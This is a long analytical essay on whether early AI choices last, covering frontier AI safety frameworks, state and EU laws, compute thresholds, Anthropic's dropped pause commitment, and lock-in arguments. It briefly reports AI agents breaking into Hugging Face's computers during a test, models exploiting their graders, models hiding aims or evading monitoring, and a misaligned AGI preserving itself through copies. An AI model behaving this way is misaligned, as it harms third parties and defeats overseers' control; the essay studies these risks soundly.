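| Early choice | Was it open? | Did a small group decide it? | Has it lasted? | Could people have known better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | The timing was, but someone would probably have developed it | Yes, a few researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind | So far, alongside newer methods with automated graders | Partly, they foresaw that models might exploit their graders |
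| Founding AI companies to make AI safer | Yes, as to who would lead and how soon | Largely, with a few investors | So far, though the companies have changed greatly | Partly, they expected competition but disagreed about its effects |
| OpenAI's nonprofit control | Yes | Yes at first, but staff, investors and state officials later mattered more | Formally, without the cap on profits | Partly, the conflict with investors was foreseeable |
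| Anthropic's training delay | Yes | Yes, the company's leaders | Too early to say | Partly, the short delay was predictable but the value of the extra safety work was not |

All of these choices are too recent to show whether they will last. Even learning from human feedback has been in wide use for only about four years, and the keyboard's makers were still redesigning their machine when it was that old. Arguments that AI could make present choices permanent would, if sound, give a reason to expect these choices to last, but those arguments aren't based on what has happened so far.

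The early safety community showed much more foresight than Sholes or Stephenson, who were not thinking about distant consequences. Its members expected AI to become very powerful when most experts did not, and some of them described reward-seeking behaviour years before anyone measured it in a leading model. This foresight helped them choose an important problem, but not judge whether building the technology themselves would make it smaller, and people who agreed about the danger made opposite choices.

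## Early AI governance work, from company policies to law

Some of the people who worried early about AI also tried to write rules for every company that builds it. Their most successful idea was to have developers publish how they will test their models for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. In three years this went from a small nonprofit's proposal to laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois. The original idea also included a promise to stop if safeguards fell behind, but that part has been much less successful.

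### From one company to sixteen

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began as a team at a research centre that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. It developed the idea under the name "responsible scaling policy". In such a policy, a developer lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone produce a biological weapon. It explains how it will test for these abilities and which safeguards it must have in place before training or releasing a model that has them, and says it will pause if the safeguards aren't ready.

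Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, a week before METR published its general proposal, and credited METR's work as the inspiration. The policy described two levels of safeguards in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped the policy would push its own staff to finish safeguards on time, encourage rivals to adopt similar policies, and eventually inform laws.

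OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such documents, now usually known as frontier AI frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. By early 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI. Several Seoul signatories had therefore not kept even the promise to publish.

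### What the laws require

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, with some exceptions | Assess and reduce severe risks, give regulators a framework and a report on each model, use outside evaluators, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
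| California's SB 53 | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, report to the state every three months on risks from internal use, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, with a more detailed framework and incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
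| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit | From January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

Under the state laws, each company writes its own framework, and the state can fine the company for not following it. In California, the fine can reach $1 million per violation. The laws do not set a maximum level of risk for models. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company followed the required procedures, but not whether its models are safe.

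The EU's code is more demanding. A developer that signs it agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and must justify that judgment to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the European market. Companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but then they have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

### Who copied whom

These rules resemble the early company policies, but that alone doesn't show that lawmakers borrowed from them. There is direct evidence for California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish frontier AI frameworks. In the law's opening findings, the legislature wrote that major developers had already made publishing them an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting enough.

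State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, also said in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the new provisions drew on the working group behind the California Report. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) traces the law's general approach to the same report. Under this approach, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims.

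New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to SB 53. When she signed it that December, she said it built on California's framework.

The evidence for Europe is less direct. Anthropic claims that the principles behind its policy helped inform the EU code, and Williams and Freund call the company frameworks a foundation for the European and American rules. But Anthropic has an interest in taking credit, and GovAI isn't a fully independent source either, because one of its researchers, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of a group that drafted the code. His role is also evidence of influence, however, since it put someone from the small field of AI governance in a position to shape the text.

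A July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly lists Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the official backers of SB 53. The first two campaign on the risks of AI.

### The stricter law that failed

Wiener had tried to go much further with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which passed the legislature in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 left out that bill's requirements for safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits, and the ability to shut a model down completely, as well as its penalties tied to the cost of the computing power used.

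Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He then commissioned the California Report.

Lawmakers also weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a later analysis for the California Assembly, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a CSIS comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found more generally that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

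The narrower law, SB 53, did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener called this a mistake. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and most of the incidents companies must report involve physical harm. SB 1047 would probably have applied, because its reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of serious harm.

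### The promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that language. Karnofsky, who once held Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board, led the work on the new version.

One reason Anthropic gave was that its test results were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time one finished. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this uncertainty left it without a strong case.

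Anthropic also argued that it could not provide the strongest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Governments had moved slowly, and if Anthropic paused by itself, less careful developers might take the lead. As a further reason, Williams and Freund report that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

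The new policy replaces the pause with two lists, one of what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against theft by foreign states moved to the second list. The company kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish safety goals, which it can miss without breaking the policy, and a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months.

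Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the old commitment was binding. A footnote had always allowed exceptions, but many readers had not understood this, and Anthropic had not corrected them. In 2023 the footnote covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened the exception to any competitor about to reach one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

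Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the change. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. A pause would have signaled that the danger was serious because it required a sacrifice. A report that admits a high risk and justifies going ahead will attract less attention. They also noted that Anthropic would mostly be assessing its own work, and that its reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation.

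They became more positive after a closer look. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. That seems a fair view of the new policy, but it also implies severe criticism of the old one. The company abandoned the best-known early commitment in AI governance after less than two and a half years, before it had ever been tested.

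Nobody outside Anthropic could have enforced the promise, whereas the biologists' guidelines after Asilomar were tied to NIH grants. SB 53 would not have helped much, because it lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. Anthropic has also written a separate document to comply with the laws, so its responsible scaling policy can promise more without creating a legal duty. Anthropic delayed pretraining in November 2026, which suggests it may still choose to wait, but no rule required the delay.

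### Thresholds of computing power

Lawmakers needed a way to say which models the rules cover. They chose the number of arithmetic operations used in training, because a developer can estimate it in advance. For the first stage of training, a common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of text.

Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 20 trillion pieces of text, each about as long as a short word, takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the American threshold of 10^26. Later training adds to the total.

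The figure of 10^26 comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report on models above that size, when probably none yet existed. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, but SB 1047 had already used the same threshold, and SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 used it later.

A fixed compute threshold can capture ordinary models as computing becomes cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predicted that between 103 and 306 models would be above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. A relative threshold would be steadier. They expected a rule covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest one so far to capture about 14 to 16 new models a year.

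The opposite problem is that better methods let developers build very capable models with less computation. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. A colleague of Kaplan's said the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Another participant in the thread pointed out that the largest Claude models may have exceeded 10^26 operations.

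This matters because the state laws use the threshold twice. A developer comes under them once it has trained a single model with more than 10^26 operations. But the duty to publish a safety report applies to each new frontier model, and a model below the threshold doesn't count as one. A company could therefore release some of the world's most capable models without a legally required report. A developer that always stayed below the threshold would have no duties under these laws. Many models below the state threshold probably exceed the EU's lower one.

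Kaplan's disclosure also bears on a dispute in Washington. In October, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked a draft federal bill that he attributed to Anthropic, arguing that its threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover much smaller companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that leading models used about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Kaplan's disclosure four days later shows that the 10^27 figure is a poor guide to Anthropic's models. It doesn't address Sacks's other concern, that a low threshold would burden start-ups and help large companies like Anthropic.

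### How the thresholds can change

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and the AI Office can exempt a model above it or include one below it. California's threshold is harder to change. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the bill's definition by regulation every year, and an early version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general. Lawmakers replaced that power with a yearly report in which the state's technology department recommends changes, but only the legislature can act on them. The first report is due by 1 January 2027 (State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

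*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, also lists the department's criteria for a good definition, which should be simple, let outsiders verify who is covered, and, if possible, let developers know before training begins whether they are covered. These aims are sensible, but they favour counting the operations used in training over measuring what a finished model can do.

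OpenAI's chief scientist suggested that companies set shared limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure ignores reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic would rather judge finished models by their abilities, their capacity to evade monitoring and their part in developing new AI, with outside evaluators checking the results. These tests would measure danger better, but nobody could apply them before training.

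The American threshold is at most a weak case of lock-in. States have a reason to use the same number, since companies then need only one test of whether the rules apply to them, and each new law that uses it strengthens that reason. But a legislature could change the number with a short amendment, and no one would have to replace equipment or learn a new skill, so it is much easier to change than the 32-bit internet address was to replace.

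### The position in December 2026

The federal government, which had long opposed state rules of this kind, has recently adopted some of the same ideas. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

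Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates the companies agreed in December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. No date has been set for the auditors to finish. Illinois will make audits compulsory, but not until a year later.

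California is also considering stronger rules. In November the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models only in August 2026, so it is too early to say how strictly it will use that power.

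Attempts to override the state laws have so far failed:

- In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) recounts.
- That December, congressional leaders kept a similar provision out of a defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).
- An executive order the same month threatened to withhold broadband funds from states with burdensome AI laws. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*).

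The most serious attempt is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that it would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. But the bill's own rules for frontier models closely follow those of California, New York and Illinois, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Amodei was still appealing for a federal law at the end of November.

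The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress rarely overrides state laws on a new technology without replacing them with a federal rule. The duty to publish a framework might therefore survive even if Congress overrides the state laws that created it, much as Excel kept VisiCalc's cell labels after VisiCalc was gone.

### Whether similar laws would have come anyway

Events explain the change in Washington better than early governance work does. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the administration's position after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then the administration had dismissed concerns about AI and national security and had mainly tried to block state laws. The history of audits also supports this explanation. California failed twice to require them, first when Newsom vetoed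 SB 1047 and again when lawmakers narrowed SB 53, but in 2026 Illinois required them and six companies promised them to the White House.

These events came too late to explain the first laws. The EU published its code in July 2025 and Newsom signed SB 53 that September, months before Mythos. But public concern had been growing since ChatGPT's release and would probably have led to some regulation. Disclosure is also a common first step for lawmakers who don't know enough to set detailed standards, so they might have chosen it even without METR or Anthropic.

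Lawmakers had other options. In May 2023 Altman proposed to a Senate committee that a new agency license the most powerful models. California could also have relied on liability for harm, or waited for Congress. CSIS's finding suggests that the framework approach won because companies that already published frameworks had less reason to fight a law requiring them. The early work therefore probably sped up the first laws and influenced what they required, although some law on frontier AI was likely by the late 2020s anyway.

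On the four tests, the form of the rules was open, at least between 2023 and 2025. Small groups had real agency. METR and Anthropic proposed the first policies, campaign groups backed SB 53, and a GovAI researcher helped to draft the EU code. But they could only achieve what governors and industry would accept, as the veto of SB 1047 showed. After only three years, it is uncertain whether the rules will last, though publication has lasted better than the promise to pause.

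Early participants' predictions have a mixed record. METR and Anthropic correctly expected that governments might turn voluntary policies into law, and they planned for dangers that their models did not yet pose, but they wrongly expected tests to give clear warnings. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 was partly right, since some leading models now fall below its size limit, but he signed SB 53 with the same limit a year later. Nobody has yet shown that the laws make a catastrophe less likely. So far they have mainly produced information about the risks, and its value depends on whether regulators act on it.

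## Whether AI would preserve early choices for longer

Some writers expect early choices about AI to outlast any railway gauge or keyboard layout, because AI could remove the forces that usually undo such choices. Others expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies.

### Why competition undoes early choices

Garfinkel, who raised the question about the Englishman of 1780, could name few choices that had lasted for centuries. The clearest were choices about major religions, some of which have lasted for thousands of years. People could have predicted which choice would be good in even fewer cases, because it is hard to guess whether people will still want a feature that stays fixed while everything around it changes. In 2018 Garfinkel thought irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely any time soon, even if progress was rapid.

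Allan Dafoe, who leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has suggested that military and economic competition explains why so few choices last. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that a technology only creates an option, and that competition forces people to take it. A country can ignore an invention for a while, but if a rival gains an advantage from it, the country must eventually adopt it or lose resources to the rival.

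Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in the early 1600s. They gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. By his account Japan lost the technology for about two centuries, though historians dispute how completely guns disappeared. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to modernise the country. The shoguns' choice had lasted only while Japan was protected by the sea and by other countries' lack of interest, which were outside the shoguns' control.

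Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that governments adopt new technology faster when they fear attack or coercion by other countries.

Dafoe also thinks competition can counteract attempts to steer a system. He suggested that without the safety researchers who developed learning from human feedback, it might have arrived only two years later than it did, because companies needed something like it to make chatbots worth selling. He still considers safety research a very good bet, and recommends working on problems that companies would not otherwise solve in time, such as AI systems that hide their aims.

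However, competition removes only those early choices that put somebody at a disadvantage. A railway gains nothing by leaving the standard gauge, so competition helps to preserve that standard. Anthropic's promise to pause could have put the company at a disadvantage, and it did not last. If Dafoe is right, rules that are easy to follow, such as publishing a framework, should last longer than burdensome ones. Research that makes a safeguard less burdensome may then do more to preserve it than a promise to accept the burden.

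The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" is the stronger claim that, unless technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology allows. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that this in effect denies long-run path dependence. But the order in which technologies arrive could still matter a great deal. Sandberg argues that if people had developed vaccines before they began long sea voyages, they could have prevented the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

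Sandberg also looked at past bans, which tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, few people want it, and a single authority can enforce the ban. Training the most advanced AI models meets only the first condition, and more efficient methods may reduce the need for such facilities. Early participants are therefore more likely to affect which safeguards exist when powerful AI arrives than whether it arrives.

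### How AI could remove the usual causes of change

William MacAskill accepts that societies have always changed, but he doesn't accept that they must keep changing. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, he compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. He draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, an October 2022 Forethought article by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the mental work that people can.

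Regimes have often ended because their rulers died, the next generation had different values, or outsiders defeated them. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass.

MacAskill thinks AI could remove all three causes of change:

- **Death.** A ruler could train an AI system to imitate him closely, or live indefinitely thanks to medicine that AI helped to develop. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the government, the police and the army with copies of himself.
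- **Changing values.** Most new minds may be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences. A dictator would not need to watch a population designed to agree with him.
- **Rivals.** Very fast progress in AI could turn one country's small lead into dominance over all the others. Alternatively, defence could become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anybody.

The last possibility is a direct answer to Dafoe, because competition cannot undo a choice once there are no competitors able to exploit it.

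MacAskill's central cases differ from lock-in as economists use the term. Typists keep QWERTY because switching is difficult, whereas the rulers in MacAskill's cases could change course whenever they liked but would not want to. Finnveden and colleagues therefore define a feature as becoming locked in at a given time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards.

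### An institution enforced by copies of an AI system

The most detailed mechanism is a constitution that AI enforces. MacAskill supposes that one country, company or alliance already dominates the world, and describes four steps:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that do not.
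3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the American Constitution means. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems were built to do.

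Copying helps protect against corruption. Suppose there are five copies, each with a 1 percent chance of corruption in any year, and every year the operators restore any copy that differs from the majority. The system fails only if at least three copies are corrupted in the same year. If the faults are independent, the chance of that in any year is about 1 in 100,000. The protection disappears if all five copies have the same flaw, or if one attacker can reach them all.

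The mechanism depends on several assumptions:

- Engineers can give an AI system a complicated goal and confirm that it has it. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 suggest that this is difficult.
- The original can interpret the constitution sensibly in situations its makers never imagined. A perfect copy also preserves their mistakes.
- One group, or several groups bound by a treaty, gains control of nearly all military and police power before anyone can stop it.
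- That group wants a permanent arrangement and leaves no easy way to amend it.
- No war, disaster or unforeseen technology destroys the copies or defeats the enforcers.

If only the first assumption fails, the outcome might still last, because an AI system with the wrong goal could protect itself by the same methods. But no early participant would have chosen that outcome.

Even supporters of the argument see this part as underdeveloped. Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he listed lock-in among the weakest points of the series and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill isn't confident that lock-in will occur either, but considers it fairly likely within the lifetime of people now alive. He makes a good case that technology could remove some old limits on permanent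 rule. It is much less certain that anyone could meet all the conditions at once, since no existing institution does.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University reject the idea of sudden change behind these scenarios. They compare AI with electricity and expect its transformative effects to take decades, according to *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their argument.

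Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes four stages between a technical advance and its effects on society. Developers build a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to change direction. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even AI systems able to improve themselves would face limits outside their design, such as slow institutions. They want governments to focus on how people use AI and on resilience, the ability to cope with harms that nobody predicted.

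If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, today's early participants have no special advantage, because people at later stages will have many opportunities of their own. They add that someone at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face's computers during a test, which is evidence against the claim that risks appear only when people deploy AI.

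Slow adoption does not guarantee easy correction either. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are plain. Slow institutions can delay the spread of AI and then preserve early mistakes in how people use it. But AI could weaken some kinds of technical lock-in, for example by making it much cheaper to rewrite old programs in C.

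Narayanan and Kapoor do not predict what will follow the world they describe, and they accept that parts of their framework may eventually need revision. Their argument is therefore stronger against lock-in in the next few years than against lock-in ever happening.

### The arithmetic of persistence

Small differences in the yearly risk of an override have very large effects over time. If that risk is a constant *p*, a choice lasts 1/*p* years on average, and its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*.

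| Yearly chance of override | Average duration | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0.6% | Practically none |
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% |

Nobody knows which row applies to choices about AI. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the yearly risk is 5 percent, as for a fairly fragile policy, and a 10 percent chance that AI will reduce it to 0.1 percent. The expected duration is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 118 years, and 100 of those years come from the unlikely case. Someone could therefore agree with Garfinkel that most early choices disappear and still think that AI offers an unusual chance to shape the long run. But the estimate depends heavily on the probability of the lower risk, and history provides almost no evidence about that probability.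 If it is 1 percent instead of 10, the expected duration falls to about 30 years.

The yearly risk may also fall over time. MacAskill describes leaders who secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage has a 90 percent chance of success, the leaders have a 35 percent chance of completing ten stages, totaling 10,230 years. A constant risk of 1 percent a year would give them about the same chance of lasting the first decade, but practically no chance of lasting all 10,230 years. To achieve escape velocity, the leaders would have to keep finding ways to lower the yearly risk.

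Making a long-lasting choice gives early participants little leverage if others would soon have made the same choice. If researchers introduce a safeguard that lasts 1,000 years, but someone else would have introduced it five years later, the researchers have added only five years of protection. If there is instead a 20 percent chance that nobody else would ever have introduced it, their expected contribution is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1,000, or 204 years, of which 200 come from that 20 percent chance.

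The exception is when lock-in occurs during the five years, because the early start then determines whether the permanent arrangement includes the safeguard. If the chance of lock-in is 1 percent a year, a five-year lead has about a 5 percent chance of covering it, which adds about 50 years to the expected contribution. Even if safety researchers gained two years on human feedback, as Dafoe estimates, their work may still be important, because its value depends partly on what happens in those two years.

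### Early control and late knowledge

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects. The idea comes from a 1980 book by the social scientist David Collingridge. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his warning that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology's effects become visible only as people turn it into products, use them widely and build them into economic life. The dilemma is much worse in MacAskill's scenarios because late control might become impossible.

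Collingridge's main remedy was to make decisions easier to correct. He recommended keeping several technical options available, choosing technologies that still work tolerably when people make mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few large ones that need expensive, specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite his dilemma often but rarely engage with the rest of his argument.

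For AI, this advice favours rules that officials can update and counts strongly against a permanent constitution enforced by machines. It also suggests that early participants should try to establish lasting procedures for correcting mistakes, which require less foresight than permanent answers. The review committees that followed Asilomar, for example, outlived most of the restrictions they applied.

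In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked which kinds of work lose value when done early. He called the main problem nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on a distant danger may pick the wrong danger or remedy, or do work that mainstream researchers would have done anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

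Other kinds of work are more valuable when started early. Choosing a better direction helps more before people have invested in a worse one. People who acquire training and political influence sooner can use them for longer. Recruitment can compound, and Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later. He also saw some reason to start research early if it must pass through many stages in sequence, but was unsure how many years it would need.

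In a survey Ord cited, the median expert in 2014 gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and turning to specific risks in later decades. Christiano's experience partly supports this advice, since much of his follow-up research on human feedback had to wait for larger models. But the early research also brought the field credibility and recruits, which Ord had accepted as reasons to do some technical work early.

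The case for postponing technical work is now weaker, because the decade Ord had in mind ended in 2024 and current models have given researchers much more specific problems to study. In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody should be sure when AI will have transformative effects, and that people should plan a portfolio of work that suits many possible dates.

### Who would be powerful at the time

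If AI does lock in some features of society, whoever is powerful when that happens will have the most influence. MacAskill gives the example of dividing up other star systems. If the first to arrive could keep them, the strongest groups of the time would get the most, and if they were auctioned, the richest would. Neither method would reward people for having worked on AI safety in 2017 or written the first AI laws.

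Early participants could still influence such a moment through people or institutions. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he joined DeepMind because decisions at turning points depend heavily on who is in the room and what ideas they bring. MacAskill suggests the founders of the United States might prove an example of influence through institutions. Their liberal values have survived in modified form for over 250 years, and would last much longer if the United States developed superintelligent AI first and built those values into institutions that AI enforced. The founders wanted their values to last but could not have foreseen this way of preserving them.

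An early rule becomes permanent only if it survives until lock-in and the people then in charge adopt it. If a rule has a 5 percent risk of being overridden each year, it has a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 years. If the people in charge then have a 25 percent chance of adopting it, its overall chance of becoming permanent is 9 percent, even assuming that lock-in happens.

MacAskill partly answers Garfinkel's doubt that anyone can judge in advance what should last. He argues that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be cruel, and that they don't have to hear opposing views. It is therefore easier to predict that a global dictatorship would be bad than to write a constitution that will still be good in a thousand years. Limits on concentrated power are easier to justify in advance than most early choices. The case that they would last is weaker, because the people best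 able to remove them would also gain the most from doing so.
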